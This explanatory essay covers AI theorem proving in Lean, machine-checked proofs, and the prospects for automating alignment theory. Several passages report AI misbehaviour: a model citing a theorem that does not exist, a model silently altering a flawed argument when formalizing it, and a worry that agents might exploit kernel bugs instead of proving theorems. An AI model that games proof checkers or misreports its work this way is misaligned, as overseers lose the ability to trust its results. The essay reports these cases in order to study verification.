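# Automated theorem proving and the prospects for machine-assisted alignment theory

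## What would it mean to automate alignment theory?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. It matters most for systems more capable than the people supervising them, and those are also the hardest to study. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can measure the alignment of such a system directly, because that would mean observing it where it could do serious harm. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a network's internals. They then have to judge how much these reveal about alignment itself.

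A leading proposal, which Bowkis and colleagues examine and mostly worry about, is to have AI systems do a growing share of alignment research. AI now proves theorems very well. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Some alignment research consists of theorems too, so perhaps machines could soon take over that part. How much they could take over depends on what alignment theory contains and how much of it a computer can check.

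### Three kinds of alignment research

Much alignment research consists of experiments on models. Betley and colleagues (2025), for example, fine-tuned language models on code with security holes, and the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Anyone with access to a similar model can repeat the experiment, vary the training data and see whether the effect survives.

Formal alignment theory is alignment work in the form of definitions, theorems and conjectures. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove or refute. Standard probability theory is little help because it assumes the reasoner already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical claims. By their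 definition, a reasoner does well if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited gains at those prices while risking only a limited loss. They proved that an algorithm meeting this definition exists, though it is far too slow for practical use.

Pre-formal conceptual work is reasoning about what the problem is and which ideas matter, before there are agreed definitions to prove things about. For example, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued that training a network to do well at a task might produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal could differ from the one the training rewarded. Their paper explains its terms in words and has no central theorem. Researchers in 2019 also had few ways to test the worry on real models, so readers had to assess it by thinking and arguing about it.

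All of these examples appear in Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which sorts research by how other people can evaluate it. Carlsmith groups mathematics with physics and biology as "normal science" because humans have a good record of telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. "Conceptual research" is work that neither experiment nor formal methods can settle when someone needs to judge it. The paper by Garrabrant and colleagues falls under conceptual research even though it contains theorems. Its proofs are as checkable as any, but none of them addresses whether resistance to clever traders is the right idea of good reasoning.

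### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most current AI mathematics uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 and that a nonprofit, the Lean FRO, now develops. The organization's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, distinguishes between using a computer to find a proof and using it to verify an existing one. Lean has tools for finding proofs, but its main purpose is verification. Every step must be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately by the axioms.

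Here is a complete theorem in Lean, which the tutorial *How to read Lean* uses as an example:

```lean
theorem irrational_sqrt_two : Irrational (√2) := by
  simpa using Nat.prime_two.irrational_sqrt
```

- `theorem` is the keyword that opens a theorem.
- `irrational_sqrt_two` is its name, so that later proofs can cite it.
- `Irrational (√2)`, between the colon and the `:=`, is the claim: the square root of two is irrational.
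- `:=` marks the place where the proof starts.
- `by` means that the proof will use tactics, which are small programs that construct proof steps.
- `simpa using Nat.prime_two.irrational_sqrt` is the proof. It combines two facts that Lean's library already contains, that 2 is prime and that the square root of a prime is irrational. The tactic `simpa` then simplifies the result until it matches the claim.

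A reader who wants to know what the theorem means can ignore everything after `:=`. The definition of `Irrational` is a different matter:

```lean
def Irrational (x : ℝ) :=
  x ∉ Set.range ((↑) : ℚ → ℝ)
```

The symbol `ℝ` stands for the real numbers and `ℚ` for the rational numbers. In Lean, the rational number 5 and the real number 5 have different types, so the arrow `↑` stands for the function that takes each rational number to its real counterpart. The function's range is the set of its outputs, and `x` is irrational if it lies outside that range. The formal statement consists of the claim and every definition it depends on.

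Suppose someone had defined `Irrational` to mean "not a whole number". Lean would accept the definition, and the theorem about √2 would still have a proof and the same name, but one half would now count as irrational. A formal statement is faithful if it means what people intended, and a person has to read the definitions to check that.

Lean uses a small core program, called the kernel, to accept or reject proofs. Tactics can be long, complicated and full of bugs without doing much damage, because the kernel rejects the faulty proofs they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean's designers keep the kernel separate from everything else for this reason. The separation also lets outsiders write their own checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists several that have each checked all of Lean's main library, the fastest in 63 seconds.

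*Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that this library, Mathlib, held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by August 2026, many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors. The proof about √2 takes one line only because somebody had already added the theorem about primes to Mathlib. A theorem about objects that the library lacks takes far more work, because someone must first define those objects and usually prove a number of basic facts about them.

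People can also leave a proof out by writing `sorry` in its place. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder for which Lean gives a warning. It uses a special axiom that can prove anything, so a finished proof must not contain it. A theorem may look complete in the editor while a lemma it relies on still ends in `sorry`, so Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem uses, directly or indirectly.

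The `sorry` placeholder is a convenient way to hand work to an AI system. In the talk *Lean: How AI and Proof Automation Are Changing Mathematics*, de Moura (2026) describes giving the coding agent Claude Code a file with a definition of the sum of the whole numbers up to *n*, the claim that twice this sum equals *n*(*n* + 1), and `sorry` in place of the proof. The agent replaced `sorry` with a proof by induction, and the kernel accepted it. An open conjecture in Lean has the same form, a formal statement followed by `sorry`.

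Most mathematics exists only in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate it into a formal language such as Lean before a computer can check it. Autoformalization is the use of AI for that translation. In 2023 Terence Tao and collaborators took three weeks to translate a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a problem about sums of sets. Rothgang lists the project among the notable ones of its time, and the tutorial chapter *Artificial Intelligence* puts the translation at roughly 20,000 lines of Lean. De Moura reports that by spring 2026 an AI system had translated the proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, producing more than 200,000 lines in two weeks. He expects AI to draft formal statements as well as proofs, but still leaves it to humans to read a statement and confirm that it is what they meant.

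### The steps of theoretical research

Proving things is only part of what theorists do, and mathematicians divide up the rest in various ways. *First Proof*, by Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), set AI systems ten unpublished research questions and explained that this tested only a small part of research. Someone must first choose the questions and invent definitions and frameworks before there is a well-posed statement to prove. For example, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture needed William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's equations for how such objects change over time. Liu adds stages that come after the proof, such as understanding why it works and applying it elsewhere. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) includes refutation alongside proof, which seems right, since many conjectures turn out to be false.

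Put together, these accounts suggest seven steps. The table follows them through the work of Garrabrant and colleagues.

| Step | In the work on unproved mathematical claims | Can a proof assistant judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a question | How should a reasoner assign probabilities to claims it cannot yet settle? | No |
| 2. Choose definitions | Probabilities are market prices; a good reasoner's prices resist exploitation | Only whether the definitions are well formed |
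| 3. State a conjecture | Some algorithm meets the definition | Only whether the statement is well formed |
| 4. Prove or refute it | Construct an algorithm and show that it works | Yes |
| 5. Check the proof | Go through every inference | Yes |
| 6. Interpret the result | Work out what it means for real systems with limited computing power | No |
| 7. Apply it | Use it to build or test an AI system | Only where the application is itself a theorem |

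Lean rejects a definition that applies an operation to the wrong type of object, such as one that takes the square root of a triangle, but it has no test for whether a well-formed definition is useful or a conjecture is worth studying. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example of 17 plus 18 equals 35, a trivial statement that Lean will certify. Journals assess both whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and Lean helps only with correctness.

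A proof assistant can check only proofs written in its language, so an argument in English must be translated before step 5 becomes automatic. A "yes" at step 4 means that the software can recognize a successful proof or refutation once somebody supplies one. A person or an AI system may take years to find one, or may never find one.

Step 7 is mixed. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* treats the claim that a piece of software or hardware meets its specification as a theorem like any other, and Lean can check the proof. But someone must first describe the system mathematically, which is much easier for a sorting program than for a language model. In practice, people also return to earlier steps, repairing the conjecture when a proof fails and going back to the definitions when nobody can interpret a result.

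### Two questions

"Automating alignment theory" can therefore mean different amounts of work. In the narrow sense, people choose the questions, definitions and conjectures and decide what to do with the results, while AI systems supply proofs that a kernel can check. In the broad sense, AI systems carry out all seven steps at the level of expert researchers. Claims about how near automation is can be true in the narrow sense but false in the broad one.

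*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an online post from December 2024, argued that AI could automate formal alignment theory before it automates alignment experiments. Machine-checked proof gives AI an unusually clean training signal, since a proof either passes or fails, and the post's author expected AI to become good at proving theorems before it became good at long, open-ended projects. On this view, theorists had two or three months to write down formal definitions and prepare banks of 100 to 1,000 questions each. One reader agreed with the direction but thought the window might last several years. The author, an undergraduate, then spent some weeks learning Lean and reported that the question bank did not exist because nobody had yet formalized most of the objects needed to state the questions, such as Nash equilibria and computational complexity.

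Carlsmith is hopeful about both kinds of work but puts most weight on experiments. Researchers can alter a model, look inside it and rerun a test at computer speed, which few other sciences allow. Carlsmith would automate experimental work early and use it to find out how far to trust AI on conceptual research. Parts of experimental work are also hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names its test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Judging what a result implies about a more capable system is also less clear-cut than writing the experiment's code, which can be as well defined a task as proving a theorem.

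Formal theory and pre-formal conceptual work may differ in kind, or only in how fully the ideas have been written down. If they differ in kind, AI could become excellent at steps 4 and 5 without advancing the conceptual work much. If they differ only in degree, easily produced proofs might help with the earlier steps too, for instance by quickly showing that a proposed definition has absurd consequences. A contributor to the online discussion of *Why theorems a brief defence* thought that formulating the right alignment theorem was probably harder than proving it, and that nobody yet knew what kind of theorem to aim for. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that Carlsmith underrates how much ordinary experimental science already depends on conceptual progress.

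## How well can AI now prove theorems?

AI became good at proving theorems very quickly, as *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* had predicted. High school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI systems. The Riemann hypothesis was proved little more than two years later.

### From school competitions to open problems

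In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems needed up to three days per problem. A year later, an OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to the technology news site The Sociable.

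Olympiad problems have short solutions that the organizers already know, and contestants train on thousands of similar ones. First Proof's unpublished questions were closer to research because they came up in mathematicians' own work. In the project's February 2026 round, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confidently presented proofs for all ten questions, but experts found only two correct, according to The Sociable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also entered internal systems. OpenAI thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, and DeepMind claimed six correct proofs. First Proof neither graded these entries nor checked how much people had helped.

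*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round, in which the organizers ran every test themselves. They chose ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and made sure that several public models could not solve them in half an hour. Four systems then had 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single fixed prompt. The others were "harnesses", programs that university teams built to call public models many times per problem. Thirty expert referees helped grade the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts at all ten cost $117 in total, while the most expensive harness cost $4,799.

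The systems did best on problems that resembled published ones. Three of them solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related question. They copied some of Schwartz's labels for points and did not properly credit his paper. But on a problem about randomly perturbed differential equations, one system took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

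No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to solve it by citing a theorem from an earlier paper that would have immediately implied the result, but the paper contains no such theorem. Referees saw milder versions of this throughout, in solutions that covered routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments". An expert may need hours to notice such a gap, whereas Lean will not accept a proof that has one.

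By then AI had also begun to settle questions that no human had answered. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians soon used the result in their own work. Paul Erdős posed the conjecture and left thousands of other such questions. Many of AI's early successes in research mathematics were answers to these questions, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes.

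In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. For example, the model proved that finite permutations cannot approximate some infinite groups, and that even rough solutions to a geometric problem related to post-quantum cryptography are hard to compute. The tokens used to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at a public model's prices. People then prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. In September, another unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem (Willison, 2026), which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

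### Inside a research run

The best-documented example of how an AI system does this kind of work is also from August 2026. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at points called its zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Over many decades, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

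Claude got there by accident, after Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. In the first session Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are further instances of the model that each work on part of the problem. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Such checks quickly eliminate bad ideas, because an inequality that fails for known zeros is not worth trying to prove. Sumner mostly sent encouragement along the lines of "keep going". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, roughly the length of two hundred novels.

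The proof uses ideas that were already published. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, which relied on the Riemann hypothesis, and several recent papers showed how to use these techniques without that assumption. Claude combined those papers with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof centers on a quadratic form, which assigns a number to each function in a certain space. Zeros on the line make the form positive in some directions, and zeros off the line make it negative in others. Claude then used an inequality that bounds the number of directions in which the form is not zero, given only two kinds of average.

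A simple inequality related to that one shows how to count things using averages. If a list of numbers adds up to *T* and their squares add up to *S*, then at least *T*²/*S* of the numbers are not zero. So a list with sum 10 and sum of squares 20 must have at least five nonzero entries, even if nobody can see the individual entries. Similarly, number theorists can compute certain averages over all the zeros without locating each one.

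Once Claude had a candidate proof, some subagents reviewed the argument or searched for counterexamples, and others proved the result again from scratch. Claude also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had found the result before. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the work, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Meanwhile, Claude and another Anthropic employee produced a Lean version of the proof.

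This way of working depends on quick and reliable checks. With 650 failed ideas for one success, a process that accepted even a few percent of bad arguments would have produced more false theorems than true ones. In mathematics, subagents can test ideas numerically and look for counterexamples, and the proof assistant's kernel makes the final check. In pre-formal conceptual work, they could still criticize one another's reasoning, but no kernel could verify the result.

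### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyzed the release four days later. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover roughly 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. About 234 problems were therefore fully solved, or 6% of those posed. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%.

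Counterexamples account for only 78 of the 372. This matters because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching many cases, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The average excludes the roughly 3,600 attempts that yielded no result. If those ran for as long, each success cost about eleven times as much, which is still little compared with a mathematician's salary. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders cannot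 tell how much the wording of the other prompts helped.

The most celebrated paper proves a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new papers in the release, and a mistake in either could invalidate it.

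*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first reactions, including one from Roman Sauer. Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from the theory of dynamical systems, and he had recently used it in a paper on curvature. The trick and the paper appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as could be. Claude's work on the zeta zeros also joined lines of research that people had developed separately. Finding such connections is an obvious strength for a model that has read most of the literature, though it does not explain every success.

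Some of the papers were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 more proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. These numbers are a minimum, because few experts can have read many of the 722 papers in four days.

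Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while a November 11 entry in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI has promised to add more. On either figure, most of the release depended at first on human readers to find its mistakes. Torres (2026), summarizing a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that many of the Lean proofs had not yet gone through the standard tests by November 12.

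### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who had helped to check the August result, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis six weeks later, on November 20. The method also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis for a larger family of functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with an argument that OpenAI had published in its October release.

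That argument resembled a method Sergei Stepanov had invented for a related problem. Mathematicians proved long ago that a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds for function fields, which are number systems made from polynomials instead of whole numbers. There the problem comes down to counting points on a curve. Stepanov's method constructs a function that vanishes several times at each of those points, as *x*³ vanishes three times at zero. The function's degree limits how many times it can vanish in total, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times, because the idea depends on derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the right sense.

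Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the primes. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain could substitute for one more order of vanishing. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge knew the early part of the argument well but was not an expert in the mathematics it later needed, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

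The proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper for people to read. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on November 25 Luke Sernau, with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, a more than 200-fold reduction in five days, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. People's understanding of the proof is growing more slowly. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to it in the style of ordinary number theory, and the November 22 draft was 265 pages long and still left thirteen intermediate claims unproved.

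Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this proof, which took months of expert-guided work with Claude, with the October results, most of which came from one prompt each. Alpöge's timeline gives six weeks, which is consistent with "months" because Alpöge and Claude had worked together on other mathematics before October. Alpöge had also been learning the relevant tools since student days, with this problem in mind.

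It is hard to say how much the human guidance helped. Claude reached a partial result in August with Sumner's encouragement and the whole theorem in the autumn with Alpöge's expertise, but by then it could also start from OpenAI's October argument. The question matters a good deal for alignment theory because the field is small. If one prompt per conjecture is enough, a few theorists could work through hundreds of conjectures. If hard conjectures need somebody like Alpöge, each one will occupy an expert for weeks, and the expert will have to know the subject well enough to see which simplified setting to start from.

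### What kinds of problem were these?

People had stated nearly all of these problems precisely before any AI system worked on them. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it that experts had vetted. Erdős wrote down questions for others to answer. First Proof's contributors supplied exact statements from their own research. Claude's bound on the zeta zeros was not what Sumner had asked for, but mathematicians had long ago defined the quantity it bounds and knew the existing record.

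There is much less reason than there was in the summer to suspect that AI has solved only the problems that happen to suit it, at least in well-developed fields. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. OpenAI's October release does give the suspicion some support, since the model produced nothing publishable on about nine problems out of ten. AI is also proving theorems in areas closer to formal alignment theory, which often borrows from theoretical computer science. *Transformation* reports that in November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's 2009 conjecture about quantum computing.

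AI systems do invent new mathematics while proving theorems. OpenAI's paper on the zeros near the edge of the strip introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain divisors. In the June round of First Proof, one system extended an inequality about probabilities to a family of cases that appeared to be new. In both cases the goal was to prove a given theorem, so the invention could be judged by whether it helped. Garrabrant and colleagues had no such theorem to judge their work against when they defined good reasoning as resistance to clever traders.

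Most of alignment theory also lacks a stock of precisely stated open problems to give to AI, as the undergraduate found when trying to build a question bank in Lean. As of June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI finds interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

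## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. This is more assurance than any human referee can offer, but it covers only the formal statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement people intended.

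Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the one in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove exactly that formal statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

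Software can do most of the work of answering the last three questions. The question about matching, or faithfulness, needs a reader who knows the mathematics.

### Reading the statement

Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks right. With other letters, it amounts to this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, include zero. Stating the theorem for all of `ℕ` makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts the statement as a well-formed definition. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude agents translated the proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic reports that the only Lean people wrote was the one-line goal. That line requires all three of the numbers raised to a power to be greater than zero.

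Other statements are much longer once their definitions are included. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the classification false.

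Sometimes the code states a different theorem from the paper. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been machine-checked.

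### Checking that the code proves the statement

Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had first put the code in a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles, including commands that delete files.

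It could also interfere with the check itself. Lean lets users extend its language, so a file might change what a familiar-looking statement means. Lean's developers therefore class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, whatever the AI system was trying to do, and recommend checking them with a tool named comparator. The documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes how it works:

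1. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The "solution" file states the same theorem and proves it.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox and exports the results as plain data, which cannot run commands.
3. It checks that every definition the theorem's statement uses is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
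5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through a second kernel that other people wrote.

A user still has to trust the sandbox, at least one kernel and the challenge file. If the challenge file misstates the theorem, comparator will confirm that the solution proves the misstated version.

Comparator offers much less protection when the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose the solver must provide a statement *P*, meant to be simply "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when *P* does. The solver can define *P* to be the Riemann hypothesis and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. According to Lean's documentation, which gives this example, somebody must always review such solutions separately. This seriously limits Comparator's use in alignment theory, where researchers are often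 looking for a good definition.

### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but only because the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Everything follows from `False`, so anyone who knew the trick could have "proved" any theorem. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

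The file had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. He compared them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that then breaks down too. De Moura's account is more favorable to independent checkers. Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda with an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. The false proof passed only because each program had a different bug, and a current copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

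In September the security firm Trail of Bits found another problem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying a very short, invalid proof of the theorem as checked. The next version of Lean fixed the problem.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that such bugs were rare until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. People also began to worry that an AI agent with a hard theorem to prove might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do this without being asked to, but the worry led him to write con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes standard set theory, so it also covers flaws in Lean's logic, as well as in the code. Mathematicians already had some reassurance about the logic. Benjamin Werner showed in a 1997 paper, cited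 in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), how to translate set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they answered Buzzard's four questions one by one.

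For the question about matching, they relied on Mathlib's existing statement, which requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, except at the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and at the point 1. Mathematicians have always set aside the zeros at the negative even numbers. The point 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but a Lean function must return something everywhere.

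Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical exported proofs. Members of the community then wrote a separate file that contained only the theorem's statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar feature of con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file. Several programs then checked the exported proof, including Lean's own kernel and checkers that outsiders had written in other languages.

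*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks from the day of the release. The exported proof was 62 gigabytes. Nanoda took 28 minutes to accept it on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The code had compiled under Lean 4.33.1, which had the bug that Trail of Bits found, and this was one more reason not to rely on that version alone.

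Mathlib's statement saved people a lot of work. It is one line long, and the definitions it relies on belong to a library that experts review. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described the project that added the statement to Mathlib, so the statement existed before anyone had a proof that might have tempted them to adjust it. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on arithmetic progressions, an established result about prime numbers, and that proof was a good test of the surrounding definitions.

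The generalized hypothesis took more care to state. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release supplied its own statements about the larger family of functions. Two of them need a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros at the edge of the strip, so writing ≤ instead of < would have made them false. Most definitions in alignment theory start from a worse position than either hypothesis, because Mathlib doesn't include them and no expert has reviewed a formal version.

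### When the written proof says something else

Alpöge's proof had no accompanying paper to compare with the code. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a paper, which argues that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and Lean code that proves the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the arguments differ.

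In a simple first example, ChatGPT-6 received a written proof that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored *p* as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it would make *p*(0) equal to −1 instead of 1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and its proof compiled. A person who checked only whether the Lean proof compiled might have concluded that the written proof was correct.

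The Navier–Stokes code also departs from the written argument, though here the researchers do not say that the argument is wrong. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a solution to a certain equation, using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The code also proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure, by a different method. Despite both changes, the Lean proof still reaches the final theorem. An AI system that has to produce code that compiles has a strong incentive to replace steps that fail or are merely awkward to formalize.

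Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found similar differences in Anthropic's project. Many intermediate results were narrower than those in the published papers or used different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated was an error in either version.

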